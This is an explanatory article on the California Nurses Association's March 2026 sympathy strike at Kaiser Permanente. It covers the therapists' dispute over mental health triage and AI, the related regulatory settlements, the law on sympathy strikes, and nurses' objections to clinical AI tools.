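# The California Nurses Association's Sympathy Strike at Kaiser Permanente, March 18, 2026

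## The one-day strike and the dispute behind it

On March 18, 2026, the California Nurses Association (CNA) called a 24-hour sympathy strike of more than 23,000 registered nurses at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. The nurses, who were not in contract talks themselves, struck in support of about 2,400 therapists, psychologists and social workers in a different union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW). Those workers had walked out the same morning over changes in how Kaiser screens people seeking mental health care. Both unions' announcements gave prominent attention to artificial intelligence. The therapists feared that Kaiser would use software to do parts of their work and eventually to replace some of them, and the nurses said they shared that worry. Kaiser denied having any such plan.

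### The parties

Kaiser Permanente, based in Oakland, is both an insurer and a provider of care. Members buy coverage from Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and get most of their treatment in Kaiser's own hospitals and from clinicians in the Permanente medical groups. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR, in *Kaiser to Pay $28M in Mental Health Care Settlement With DOL*, put the membership at more than 12.6 million; about 4.6 million of them live in the regions where the therapists struck. Because the system is integrated, the organization that collects a member's premium also decides who answers the phone when that member asks for a therapist, and much of the dispute was about those calls.

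CNA, which has more than 100,000 members at over 200 facilities in California, is the state affiliate of National Nurses United. The national union is the country's largest nurses' union, with more than 225,000 members. NUHW has 19,000 members in California and Hawaii, including more than 4,700 Kaiser mental health professionals. These professionals are split between a northern and a southern contract, and only the northern group struck in March. A third union, Local 39 of the International Union of Operating Engineers, announced a sympathy strike for the same day. It represents Kaiser's stationary engineers, who run boilers and other building machinery.

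In a primary strike, workers stop work over their own dispute, as NUHW's clinicians did on March 18. CNA and Local 39 called sympathy strikes, in which workers with no dispute of their own at issue stop work to support others. An informational picket is a demonstration outside a workplace by workers who are not on strike. CNA held such pickets at Kaiser in September 2026, after its own contract talks had started, and Kaiser Permanente said in *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026) that there was no work stoppage. The turnout on March 18 is hard to establish because a nurse carrying a sign outside a hospital may be striking a shift or may have the day off.

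### How Kaiser changed triage

NUHW called its walkout an unfair labor practice (ULP) strike. An unfair labor practice is conduct by an employer or a union that US labor law forbids. NUHW had filed a charge accusing Kaiser of overhauling mental health triage, which determines how urgently a patient needs care and what kind, without bargaining over the change. If the charge is upheld, strikers have stronger job protection than they would in a strike over pay or other employment terms.

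The most detailed account of the change comes from a complaint that NUHW (2025) sent in July 2025 to the California Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. The complaint is an advocacy document, but the union supported it with photographs of Kaiser's phone scripts and of a manager's message to staff. By this account, a new patient who called before January 2024 spoke for 10 to 15 minutes with a licensed therapist trained in triage. The therapist took a brief history, checked for risk of self-harm or harm to others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. Patients in crisis went to the emergency room, those at risk but not in crisis got an urgent appointment within 48 hours, and others got a therapy appointment within ten business days. New triage therapists trained for four weeks and generally needed about a year to become fully competent.

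In January 2024, Kaiser began routing new patients to a central line called "One Mental Health". Telephone service representatives, whose clerical job requires a high school diploma, answer the calls. They ask one to four scripted questions, depending on the caller's answers, and the call typically takes less than three minutes. If the caller reports thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, the representative immediately transfers the call to licensed clinicians at a regional center. Otherwise, the representative books an intake appointment or refers the caller to a class, a treatment program or an outside provider. Kaiser extended the system to returning patients in February 2025, and representatives also began booking urgent appointments in April 2025.

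Kaiser kept licensed triage, but callers now reach an operator first, and the two sides dispute who may decide that a caller needs it. NUHW reads California law as allowing unlicensed staff to ask a patient questions on a clinician's behalf, but not to use the answers to decide when the patient has to be seen.

Patients can also fill out an online questionnaire, the "e-visit", instead of phoning. Kaiser offers it for about 30 health concerns, including anxiety and depression. Jess Metzinger, a Kaiser therapist, showed the app to a television reporter on the day of the strike. It asks four questions about symptoms, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. NUHW says the tool produces a recommendation immediately, with no clinician involved, but Kaiser had written in a blog post that a health professional reviews the answers and that members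 hear back within four hours. A spokesperson told CalMatters that July that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, but gave no further detail, according to *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

The role of AI in Kaiser's triage is therefore less settled than either side's slogans suggest. A patient answering four questions might not be able to tell a fixed scoring rule written years ago from a machine-learning model, and Kaiser had not disclosed which of them, if either, it was using. In February, NUHW wrote that operators and artificial intelligence together decided the next step for most patients. By the eve of the strike, the union was more careful, attributing some decisions to operators with scripts and others to "a form of artificial intelligence" behind the questionnaire. Carolyn Staehle, a therapist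 in San Francisco, argued in the same announcement that the name hardly matters because no human is making the assessment in either case. She is probably right for the purposes of the ULP charge, since an employer can have a duty to bargain over moving work away from licensed staff whether the work goes to a clerk or to a program.

Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who had done triage since 2019, told reporters Kaiser reassigned her in May 2025, more than a year after the new phone line opened. A therapist at Walnut Creek said Kaiser had cut a triage team from nine people to three, according to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026). Therapists also say the new system sends them patients who should have been seen sooner or by someone else.

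The charge concerns the bargaining process. NUHW says that over 18 months it formally asked to bargain about the new system and sent several requests for information about the operators' work, and that Kaiser refused to bargain and did not answer the requests. In its messages to its therapists in March 2026, Kaiser discussed AI at length but did not mention the operators.

### The contract dispute

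Besides the charge, the dispute involved an ordinary contract negotiation that had gone badly. Talks began in July 2025, the old contract expired at the end of September, and the parties had met 29 times by the week before the strike. Kaiser had raised its pay offer from a 17% increase over four years to 17.5%. But the union told reporters that the strike was not about pay, and its announcements support this, as they focus on scheduling, outsourcing, layoffs and AI.

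The scheduling dispute goes back to 2022, when the same therapists struck for ten weeks. Their gains included more time for work outside appointments, such as answering patients' messages, preparing for sessions and writing notes. WSWS's *25,000 Kaiser healthcare workers carry out one-day strike* (2026), a report by a socialist news site hostile to both Kaiser and the union leadership, puts the allowance at seven hours a week. Kaiser wanted to change how it calculates that time. Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), a message to the therapists two weeks after the strike, says that management would keep the allowance at 20% but no longer count hours in training and department meetings towards it, arguing that meetings create no notes to write up. Management expected "a small reduction" in most cases. Emma Olsen, a Kaiser clinician in Vallejo and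 a union steward, said of the same demand, "They're trying to take all that time away." Kaiser's message supports a smaller cut than Olsen described, but Kaiser published no figures that would let a therapist work out the loss.

Kaiser also wanted to end a fixed ratio between new and returning patients in each therapist's schedule. The ratio is meant to keep first appointments from crowding out later ones, and NUHW counts it among the safeguards that shorten waits for return visits. Kaiser said that it had fixed the earlier delays in follow-up care, that regulators now police such delays, and that a fixed ratio therefore only keeps new patients from seeing clinicians who have openings.

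That answer has some merit. In a February 2026 settlement with the federal government, Kaiser promised to develop a process to avoid assigning intake appointments to any clinician who could not then see existing patients within the legal time limits. The ratio does nearly the same thing. However, a union can file a grievance when an employer breaks a contract term, while it must rely on the federal agency to enforce the settlement.

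On outsourcing, Kaiser said it wanted to "leverage our external network without constraint". According to NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026), Kaiser sought full autonomy to lay off therapists so that it could send more patients to outside providers, and its proposal listed severance packages. Kaiser replied that its contracts had included language on layoffs for decades and that it had never cut its mental health staff in the region.

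The last of the big disagreements was about AI. The therapists had asked for contract language barring Kaiser from replacing them with AI, and Kaiser had refused by December 2025, when the public broadcaster KQED covered the subject in a program, *Kaiser Therapists Battle to Fend Off Artificial Intelligence*. The union found the refusal telling because Kaiser had agreed in its 2025 contract with the Southern California therapists that new technology is meant to assist them, not replace them. According to the union, Kaiser's negotiators said they wanted "flexibility" when the northern bargaining team asked whether the refusal pointed to layoffs.

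The therapists understandably read these proposals together. An employer that seeks more freedom to lay people off and outsource work, without making any promise about AI, leaves room for the outcome they fear, though this is not evidence that Kaiser intends it. Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026) made clear that Kaiser was not using AI to provide therapy on the day of the strike. The union feared what would happen once the technology became good enough. Kaiser confirmed to NPR that it was evaluating tools from Limbic, a British company that sells AI assistants for patient intake and other tasks, but had not used them.

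### The settlements NUHW cites

In almost every announcement about the strike, NUHW says Kaiser is paying "over $230 million" in penalties for mental health violations. The figure correctly adds two settlements, but "penalties" describes them loosely.

Kaiser reached the larger settlement, with the California Department of Managed Health Care, in October 2023. The department had opened a broad survey of Kaiser's mental health services in May 2022, after complaints rose by 20% in a year, and a second investigation that August, a week after the therapists began their ten-week strike. According to *DMHC, Kaiser Permanente Reach Settlement Agreement* (2023), the department found that Kaiser had cancelled appointments during the strike and had in many cases failed to offer others within the legal time limits. It also found too few high-level treatment facilities in the network and weak oversight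 of the medical groups. Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine, the largest the department had ever levied on a health plan, and to hire an outside consultant to guide corrections. It separately pledged $150 million over five years for programs to improve mental health care for Californians generally, beyond what it already owed its own members. According to the department's overview of the *Kaiser Permanente Community Behavioral Health Initiative*, it did not approve Kaiser's plan for spending the $150 million until June 2026, three months after the nurses' sympathy strike.

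The US Department of Labor announced the other settlement on February 10, 2026, while NUHW's members were voting on whether to strike. The department oversees job-based health plans and enforces the federal parity law, which bars insurers from restricting mental health benefits more tightly than medical ones. It had alleged that Kaiser had too few mental health providers in its network and improperly used patients' questionnaire answers to keep them from care. Kaiser agreed to repay members at least $28.3 million for treatment they had bought outside its network. The law sets the penalty at 20% of the amount recovered, or about $5.7 million, but the department accepted half of that.

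| Date | Agency | Amount | Kind of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Managed Health Care | $50 million | Fine |
| October 2023 | California Department of Managed Health Care | $150 million over five years | Pledged investment in programs |
| February 2026 | US Department of Labor | At least $28.3 million | Repayments to members |
| February 2026 | US Department of Labor | $2.8 million | Federal penalty |

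The total is a little over $231 million, the figure KQED used in its reporting on the dispute. Fines and penalties make up about $53 million of that, less than a quarter. Kaiser must spend the rest on programs or return it to patients.

Kaiser's concessions may matter more than the sums. In the federal agreement, the US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Kaiser acknowledged that it had at times failed in its duty to ensure that the medical groups delivered mental health care promptly and appropriately. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had been too weak to rule out that providers were using scores from patient questionnaires to set the level of care. It promised that no provider in its network would base that decision solely on such a score.

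The settlement is not a verdict on the new triage system, though NUHW's announcements could easily give that impression. Kaiser handed over its documents for the federal investigations between October 2022 and October 2023, before the "One Mental Health" line opened. The scores in question came from questionnaires that patients filled in at intake and before therapy sessions, not from the e-visit. A Kaiser spokesperson told PLANSPONSOR that the settlement "does not involve current practices or issues". The dates are consistent with that claim as far as triage is concerned, but they do not show that the older problems are over. Kaiser has to send the department quarterly reports for two years on what still needs fixing.

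### From the strike vote to the picket lines

The therapists began voting in the last week of January 2026, when Kaiser already faced a much bigger strike by 31,000 nurses and other health workers in another union, the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals. NUHW's *Another Kaiser Strike?* (2026) recounts that many of the therapists visited those picket lines. Their vote closed on February 21, and two days later NUHW announced that 92% had backed a one-day strike. That was 92% of the members who voted, according to the San Francisco Chronicle report summarized in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning*. NUHW did not include the number of ballots in its announcement. The other union's members returned to work on February 24, after four weeks on strike.

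Kaiser made its third comprehensive proposal at a bargaining session on February 27, but the two sides did not reach a deal. On March 4 NUHW announced the strike for March 18, and Kaiser told its therapists the same day that it had received the notice. Neither side made a new proposal at another session on March 12. On March 16 Kaiser Permanente (2026) wrote to the therapists again, called the talk of replacing them with AI "categorically untrue" and asked them to confirm that they would come to work on the 18th.

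CNA did not publicly join the strike until shortly before it began. Its announcement, National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18*, is undated, but The Business Journal (2026), a Fresno newspaper, placed it on Monday, March 16. KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI* shows that the Chronicle reported the nurses' plans the same day. The public had less than two days' warning that the strike might involve ten times as many workers as NUHW had called out. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, CNA's president and a nurse at Kaiser in Fremont, explained the decision with the old labor motto that an injury to one is an injury to all. Kaiser replied that it was not yet bargaining with CNA and that a sympathy strike would bring neither union closer to an agreement. CNA and Local 39 both had contracts in force, which raised the question of whether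 their members could lawfully walk out.

The strike almost certainly lasted 24 hours, from 6 a.m. on Wednesday, March 18, to 6 a.m. on Thursday, March 19. NUHW gave those hours in its notice, Kaiser Permanente (2026) repeated them to its staff, and CNA announced the same hours for the nurses. Chatterjee (2026), in *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern*, reported for NPR on the 19th that a 24-hour strike had ended that day. Two other news outlets reported shorter strikes. KTVU gave the hours as 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and The Business Journal as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. The Business Journal's hours match the picketing in Fresno, which is probably where they came from, but KTVU's have no such obvious source.

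The picketing was much shorter than the strike, running from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. at Kaiser's medical centers in Oakland and Sacramento and from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa.

The day centered on Oakland, where picketers left the hospital shortly before noon and marched down Broadway to Kaiser's corporate headquarters for a rally. *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026), Marilyn Bechtel's report for the left-wing paper People's World, described hundreds of therapists, nurses and supporters. Matt Hannan, a psychologist on the bargaining committee, told them that Kaiser would not agree to contract language protecting therapists' jobs from AI. Puneet Maharaj, CNA's executive director, led a call and response about how taking on one of them meant taking on all of them. NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, closed by promising to follow Kaiser around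 the region with leaflets, starting with the Oakland Marathon.

### How many nurses stayed off work

Nearly all coverage of the nurses' strike gives the figure 23,000, which comes from CNA's announcement two days beforehand and is the number of nurses the union called out. Later reports often presented it as the number who took part. KTVU reported that about 23,000 nurses joined the picket lines. People's World wrote much the same, although its own eyewitness description put the main march in the hundreds. WSWS added the therapists and put 25,000 strikers in its headline, but its only evidence of turnout was a remark that the pickets were well attended.

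Fewer than 23,000 nurses must have been off the job, if only because hospitals staff in shifts and many of those nurses would not have been due to work in any given 24 hours. The actual number is unknown because neither Kaiser nor either union appears to have published a count of the workers who missed a shift. In its first message to the therapists after the strike, Kaiser discussed what the union had said about AI that day but not how many people stayed out. The figure of 2,400 for therapists has the same weakness because it is the size of the bargaining unit, the group of employees that one contract covers.

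There is nearly as little evidence on disruption to patients, and most of it is forecasts. Kaiser told KTVU that it had plans to keep its hospitals staffed and that some appointments might need rescheduling. LACERA, a public pension fund for Los Angeles County employees, passed on a similar warning to its members in *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations*. A Kaiser representative in Fresno, however, told The Business Journal that the strike "shouldn't impact service delivery". On the day of the strike, Kaiser said that its facilities were open. There seems to be no published figure for postponed appointments or operations.

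The lack of reported disruption is some evidence against a mass walkout, but it does not establish that most nurses worked. If a large share of the 23,000 nurses had stayed home, Kaiser would have needed thousands of replacements or would have had to postpone a lot of care, and reporters would probably have noticed. However, Kaiser had two weeks' notice of the therapists' strike and could have prepared for some absences among nurses too, and an employer has reasons not to publicize how well a strike went.

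Better evidence exists for the ten-week strike in 2022. State law requires health plans to provide timely care even while their staff are on strike, so the regulator investigated, and the number of therapy appointments Kaiser cancelled became public. NUHW has reported that number inconsistently, giving 111,803 in its January 2026 announcement and 11,803 in its February one, evidently because a digit is missing from one of them.

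## Whether nurses under contract could strike for another union

The nurses were still under a four-year contract with Kaiser when CNA called the strike. Members had ratified the contract in a vote that ended on December 2, 2022, according to National Nurses United's *21,000 Northern California Kaiser nurses ratify new four-year contract*. Most American labor contracts contain a no-strike clause, a promise not to strike while the contract runs. A union that breaks it can owe the employer damages, and the employer can fire the strikers. The nurses' walkout was probably still lawful, because in California a general no-strike clause does not by itself rule out a strike in support of another union.

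### The right to honor another union's picket line

The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs unions at most private employers, protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection". Courts have long held that this covers sympathy strikes. Judge Learned Hand reasoned in 1942 that such strikes are mutual aid because workers who walk out over a colleague's grievance can expect the same support when they have one of their own.

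A union can give up the right to strike in sympathy in a contract. But the Supreme Court requires any waiver of the right to strike to be "clear and unmistakable", so that members know what their union has given up. Disputes arise when a contract bans strikes in general terms but does not mention sympathy strikes.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, at first favored employers. In a 1985 case about the utility Indianapolis Power & Light, it presumed that a general ban on strikes included sympathy strikes. An appeals court sent the case back, and in 1988 the Board ruled that evidence of what the two sides had intended could overcome the presumption. It found that the company and the union had in effect agreed to disagree about whether the clause covered sympathy strikes, so the union had not waived the right to them. Another appeals court, the Seventh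 Circuit, reviewed that decision in 1990 and wrote that where there is evidence of intent, the employer has to show that both sides meant to include sympathy strikes.

California's leading case involved CNA. In August 1998, the union notified Children's Hospital of Oakland that its roughly 650 nurses would strike for 24 hours if the hospital's x-ray technologists, who belonged to another union, walked out. The hospital canceled some surgeries, transferred patients and stopped taking new ones. The technologists never struck, so the nurses didn't either, but the hospital sued CNA for the cost of its preparations. It relied on a clause that barred strikes, lockouts and interruptions of work while the contract was in effect.

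The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the union in *Children's Hospital Medical Center of Northern California v. California Nurses Association* (2002). It left open whether the Board's presumption was valid because it thought the presumption made little practical difference. Whatever a court presumes at the outset, the employer must prove that both sides clearly intended to ban sympathy strikes, and the court looks for that intent in the bargaining history and the parties' conduct.

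The hospital's past conduct undermined its case. In 1987 it proposed a sentence expressly banning sympathy strikes by CNA and offered to accept one of the union's proposals in exchange, but CNA refused. The hospital would have had little reason to offer this trade if it believed the contract already banned such strikes. In 1979 some nurses honored another union's picket line, forcing the hospital to close at least one unit, and the hospital did not discipline them. When CNA gave notice of a sympathy strike in 1983, the hospital raised no legal objection.

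The hospital also argued that individual nurses might be free to strike in sympathy but that their union could not call a sympathy strike, a distinction that would have mattered on March 18. The Ninth Circuit saw no basis for it, since a union that calls a strike exercises its members' rights on their behalf. The court added that the Act does not require members to vote first.

An employer can also use evidence from outside the contract to show that a union waived its right to sympathy strikes, so a union with the same clause and a less helpful bargaining history could lose. Unions sometimes overstate the decision. *FACT SHEET Sympathy Strike Dec 17* (2021), from SEIU-UHW, another Kaiser union planning a walkout in support of Local 39, told members that a contract prohibits sympathy strikes only if the union has explicitly waived them. The ruling is also regional. Labor Notes' *Sympathy Strikes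 & the Law* (2008) pointed out that the Ninth Circuit covers nine western states.

### The strike clause at Kaiser

Neither Kaiser nor CNA seems to have publicly quoted the strike clause of their 2022 contract during the March dispute, and its text is hard to find. An earlier clause is available because the two sides went to court over it. According to Courthouse News' *Kaiser Can Sue Nurses Over Sympathy Strike*, the contract that took effect on September 1, 2011, provided for "no strikes, lockouts, or other stoppages or interruptions of work" during its term. The wording is almost identical to that of the clause in the Children's Hospital case, and neither clause mentions sympathy strikes.

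Three weeks after that contract began, CNA called a 24-hour sympathy strike in support of NUHW, and as many as 17,000 Kaiser nurses took part. According to California Healthline's *Kaiser Sues Calif. Nurses Union, Claiming Recent Strike Violated Contract*, Kaiser filed a grievance on October 18, and CNA rejected it on November 7. The union argued that only it could file grievances under the contract and that the no-strike clause did not apply to a sympathy strike. Kaiser then asked a federal court to order CNA into arbitration, in which a private decision-maker, instead of a judge, rules on what a contract means.

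CNA asked the judge to dismiss the suit, but the judge refused and called the contract "ambiguous", according to California Healthline's *Judge Rejects Dismissal of Nursing Strike Lawsuit*. The judge did not find that the strike had broken the contract. The decision fits the 2002 ruling, under which courts interpret a general clause by looking at evidence of what the parties meant. The two sides later agreed to arbitrate, and a judge approved the agreement, Courthouse News reported. The result of the arbitration does not appear to be public.

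The unknown outcome of the 2011 dispute is the biggest gap in the legal analysis. If an arbitrator decided that the clause covered sympathy strikes, and the parties then renewed it unchanged, Kaiser would have had a strong argument against the 2026 strike. New wording in a later contract could also have settled the question in either side's favor. If neither happened, the 2011 dispute probably helps CNA. It shows that the two sides read the clause differently, and under the Board's 1988 decision, a known disagreement of that kind is not a waiver.

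Kaiser's later conduct also weakly supports CNA's reading. When CNA gave notice of another sympathy strike for NUHW in late 2018, Kaiser expressed disappointment with NUHW's leaders in *Notices received for NUHW strike, CNA and Local 39 sympathy strikes* and promised to put its work stoppage plans into effect. Before a sympathy strike with Local 39, two of Kaiser's nursing executives, Williamson and Hill, appealed to the nurses' sense of duty to patients in *A message to our nurses* and called taking part a "difficult decision" for each nurse. If Kaiser had been sure the strike broke the contract, it could have simply said so. Still, one letter does not give up a legal claim, and Kaiser may have had other reasons for a gentle tone.

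Kaiser publicly objected to the 2026 strike, but there is no sign that it sued CNA. A grievance would be harder to detect, since Kaiser's 2011 grievance became widely known only when the company went to court to enforce it.

### Ten days' notice

Section 8(g) of the Act also requires a union, whatever its contract says, to give a health care institution at least ten days' written notice before any strike, picketing or other joint refusal to work. Workers who strike without this notice lose the Act's protection and can be fired. The notice gives hospitals time to find replacement staff, postpone operations and move patients.

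Courts apply the notice requirement to more than full walkouts. *Union's "Orchestrated" Refusal To Work Overtime Found Unlawful* (2009), an article by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, describes an appeals court ruling against a union at a San Francisco hospital. The union had told housekeepers and linen aides to refuse overtime but had not given the hospital notice.

For a strike starting at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, March 18, Kaiser had to receive notice by about Sunday, March 8. NUHW met the deadline with its notice of March 4. The date of CNA's notice is less clear. Its public announcement on March 16 came too late to count as notice, but the law requires notice to the employer, not the public. Kaiser Permanente (2018) drew the same distinction after CNA announced the result of a strike vote, saying that the union's press release was not a strike notice and that Kaiser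 had not received one.

CNA therefore almost certainly wrote to Kaiser privately at least eight days before it told the press. NUHW's *Statewide Strike Questions and Answers*, guidance for an earlier strike, told NUHW members that both CNA and Local 39 had filed formal notices of their members' right to strike in sympathy. Kaiser also does not seem to have complained that the 2026 notice was late or missing, though it would have had good reason to if it was.

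### What the "unfair labor practice" label changes

Some accounts apply NUHW's label to the nurses' action, calling it a "sympathy unfair labor practice strike". CNA's announcement, from National Nurses United, uses "sympathy strike" throughout and does not mention an unfair labor practice. The difference affects how secure the strikers' jobs were, although neither union could determine the type of strike by naming it.

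US law lets an employer hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or other contract terms. Those strikers remain employees and can return as positions open up, though that may take a long time. An employer cannot permanently replace workers who strike over its unfair labor practices, and must take them back when they offer unconditionally to return. Sympathy strikers generally have the same status as the strikers they support. The nurses' protection from permanent replacement therefore depended on a charge that another union had filed about the work of a different group of employees.

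The answer also depended on why the therapists struck. The Board treats a walkout as a ULP strike if an actual unfair labor practice was one of its causes, even when the workers also want a better contract. The therapists had both motives. NUHW's *2,400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday, March 18* (2026) described the strike as "predicated on" the union's charge about triage, but gave much of its space to AI language, layoffs and scheduling rules in the contract talks. Having both motives would not have hurt the therapists if the Board had upheld the charge. Without an unfair labor practice, the strike would have been only about the contract, and both groups would count as ordinary strikers whom Kaiser could replace.

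However, a failed charge would not have made the nurses' strike illegal. Their right to honor the therapists' picket line did not depend on why the therapists were picketing, as long as the nurses' contract had not waived that right. In the Children's Hospital case, for example, the x-ray technologists were in ordinary contract talks.

The charge could have mattered more if the nurses' contract did bar sympathy strikes. In *Mastro Plastics* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a general no-strike clause does not stop workers from striking against their employer's unfair labor practices. The Board later limited this exception to violations serious enough to threaten the basis of collective bargaining. CNA could have argued that the exception also covers nurses supporting therapists who strike over such a violation. That argument would have been hard to win, because Kaiser's alleged violation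 was against NUHW, and a refusal to bargain over one change, even an important one, may not be serious enough.

| | If the Board upheld NUHW's charge | If the charge failed |
|---|---|---|
| The nurses' contract allowed sympathy strikes | Kaiser could not permanently replace the nurses | Kaiser could permanently replace them but not fire them for striking |
| The nurses' contract barred sympathy strikes | The nurses could try to rely on *Mastro Plastics* | Kaiser could discipline or fire them and seek damages from CNA |

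The nurses faced little risk of permanent replacement. Kaiser could not have recruited, checked and trained thousands of permanent nurses for a strike that lasted 24 hours, and there are no reports that it tried. Damages were a more realistic risk for CNA. Children's Hospital had sought them over a strike that never took place, and Kaiser's costs could have been large even if only some of the 23,000 nurses walked out.

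### NUHW's charge at the Labor Board

NUHW had filed its triage charge before the strike vote closed on February 21, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *31,000 Kaiser workers end strike, mental health clinicians back walkout*. Filing a charge does not require proof. One of the Board's regional offices investigates, and if it finds merit and the parties do not settle, it issues a formal complaint. A judge then hears the case, and either side can appeal to the Board members in Washington. The process can take years, so unions routinely call ULP strikes long before any ruling.

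No ruling on the triage charge appears to be public. The Board's online records show a different NUHW charge, NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2026), which the union filed in Oakland on May 1, more than six weeks after the strike. In it, NUHW accuses Kaiser's Northern California medical group of changing terms unilaterally and refusing to bargain in good faith. NUHW alleged the same kinds of violation over triage, but the public entry does not identify the changes, so the new charge may extend the old dispute or concern something else in the contract talks. Soon after the filing, the case was open and the charge was the only document on the docket.

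NUHW's *News & Updates* shows that the therapists have since ratified a four-year contract, apparently in November 2026. Unions often withdraw pending charges when they settle a contract. NUHW's summary of the deal does not mention the triage charge. If the union has dropped it, the Board will probably never decide whether the March walkout was a ULP strike.

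## The nurses' case on AI, layoffs and safety at work

In announcing the March 18 strike, CNA raised only one of the nurses' own concerns, artificial intelligence. National Nurses United said AI, which also concerned the therapists, was "a key concern for Kaiser nurses, as well." It did not mention layoffs, staffing, injuries or pay. In the same announcement, Dolores Trujillo, a Roseville nurse on CNA's board, objected to executives pushing "untested and potentially unsafe or ineffective A.I." on patients. Nurses had picketed over layoffs and unpaid wages, as well as AI, in September 2025. In September 2026, during their own contract talks, they picketed over staffing and AI.

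CNA's speakers also focused on AI on the day of the strike. Puneet Maharaj, the union's executive director, told the Oakland rally that AI must not replace human contact in health care. People's World also quoted Maharaj on the danger of "hallucinogenic AI technology", presumably a reference to chatbots making things up. Katy Roemer, a nurse in adult and family medicine, was milder. Insurance Journal reported that Roemer asked whether AI would benefit patients and staff or "the bottom line of the corporation", and wanted AI that is transparent and lets people do their jobs.

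### Why the union says nursing cannot be automated

National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* is the fullest statement of the nurses' position, and it bases its argument on what nurses notice at the bedside. The smell of a patient's breath, the tone of their skin or a change in their manner can reveal their condition, and often nobody has entered these signs into a computer. Software works from electronic health records and sensors, so it can use only what a person has charted or a device has measured. The union concludes that judging how ill a patient is, choosing treatment and deciding how many nurses a unit needs all require a nurse's own assessment.

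The union also argues that understaffing makes patient data less accurate. Many hospitals use software to score each patient's acuity (how ill or fragile they are) and predict how many hours of nursing they will need. The scores depend on nurses entering their observations promptly, but nurses on a short-staffed unit chart late. The software then underrates their patients' acuity and managers assign too few nurses, which delays charting further. Cathy Kennedy, a CNA president who then worked at Kaiser in Roseville, called this "a vicious cycle" in a 2024 statement from National Nurses United.

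Kennedy's argument is the union's best, because even a perfect program would underrate a patient whose chart was three hours out of date. But the argument relies on charting being slow, and software that wrote the notes automatically might shorten the delay. The union opposes that software too, because it thinks automatic notes miss important details.

The union also objects to how AI could affect nurses themselves. Software makers do not have to disclose how their products reach a result, yet a nurse who follows a wrong recommendation could lose their license. The hospital and the software company might both refuse responsibility. The union also fears that breaking nursing into separate tasks, each with its own program, will erode the judgment nurses build over years of practice. It expects employers to use the same systems to monitor their staff.

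National Nurses United argued in its magazine in 2024 that developers and employers should have to prove a tool is safe, effective and equitable before anyone uses it on patients. Deborah Burger, then the union's president, went further that May and called for "an immediate pause" on AI in health care.

The union's two main claims, that nursing judgment can never be automated and that AI tools need proof, lead to different policies. Test results hardly matter if the first claim is true, while the second implies that nurses should accept tools that pass. The union can hold both views by banning software that replaces nurses and requiring proof for software that helps them, and it does say that nurses embrace technology that complements their skills. The demand for proof is easier to defend because it doesn't require predicting what AI will never be able to do.

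CNA members had made this case to Kaiser nearly two years before the strike. On April 22, 2024, they protested outside the San Francisco Medical Center while Kaiser held a conference that featured its use of AI. KQED reported a crowd of about 200, many with signs reading "Trust nurses, not AI" and "Patients are not algorithms". Nurses used the same slogans at later protests.

### The tools nurses object to at Kaiser

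Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reported complaints from CNA members that Kaiser's version of Epic, a widely used electronic health record system, contributes to understaffing. They said it leaves out some time-consuming work, such as preparing chemotherapy. A unit could then appear fully staffed while one of its nurses was busy with uncounted work. Kaiser says it developed its patient classification system with CNA nurses.

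Kaiser's early-warning system, Advance Alert, analyzes patient data every hour to find people who may be getting worse. The union says such systems in general send nurses to false alarms and miss patients whose decline a hands-on examination would have caught. According to 404 Media's *Nurses protest AI automation*, Kaiser estimated that Advance Alert saves 500 lives a year. If that figure is even roughly right, a pause on AI of the kind Burger wanted would have led to more deaths at Kaiser, and the union needs evidence about Advance Alert itself to support its case against early warnings.

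AI scribes affect nurses less directly. The clinicians who use Kaiser's scribe, Abridge, are doctors and therapists, according to *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), an investigation by The Markup, now part of CalMatters. Nurses still have to work from other clinicians' notes, so an omission could affect them later. The Markup also found that Kaiser uses a system called Preventus in deciding when to discharge patients.

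The nurses have said much more about remote monitoring. Hospitals often place a sitter in the room with a patient who is confused, has dementia or might fall. With a "virtual sitter", one technician watches four patients through cameras. In the Vallejo Sun's *Vallejo Kaiser nurses picket to address layoffs, staffing shortages and AI*, emergency room nurse Raquel Benito described Kaiser's trial of virtual sitters. Kaiser was running the trial from hubs in Vallejo, Vacaville, Antioch and Walnut Creek, over the nurses' objections, and Benito said a patient fell in the first week.

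Amy Scott-Slovick, who has worked at Kaiser in Walnut Creek for 29 years, made a similar complaint to Local News Matters in September 2026. When a patient tries to get out of bed, the remote monitor alerts the hospital staff, and a nurse may have to leave another patient to respond, whereas a sitter would already be in the room. Scott-Slovick argues that the camera shifts part of the sitter's work to a nurse who has other patients, so Kaiser has eliminated less work than its savings suggest.

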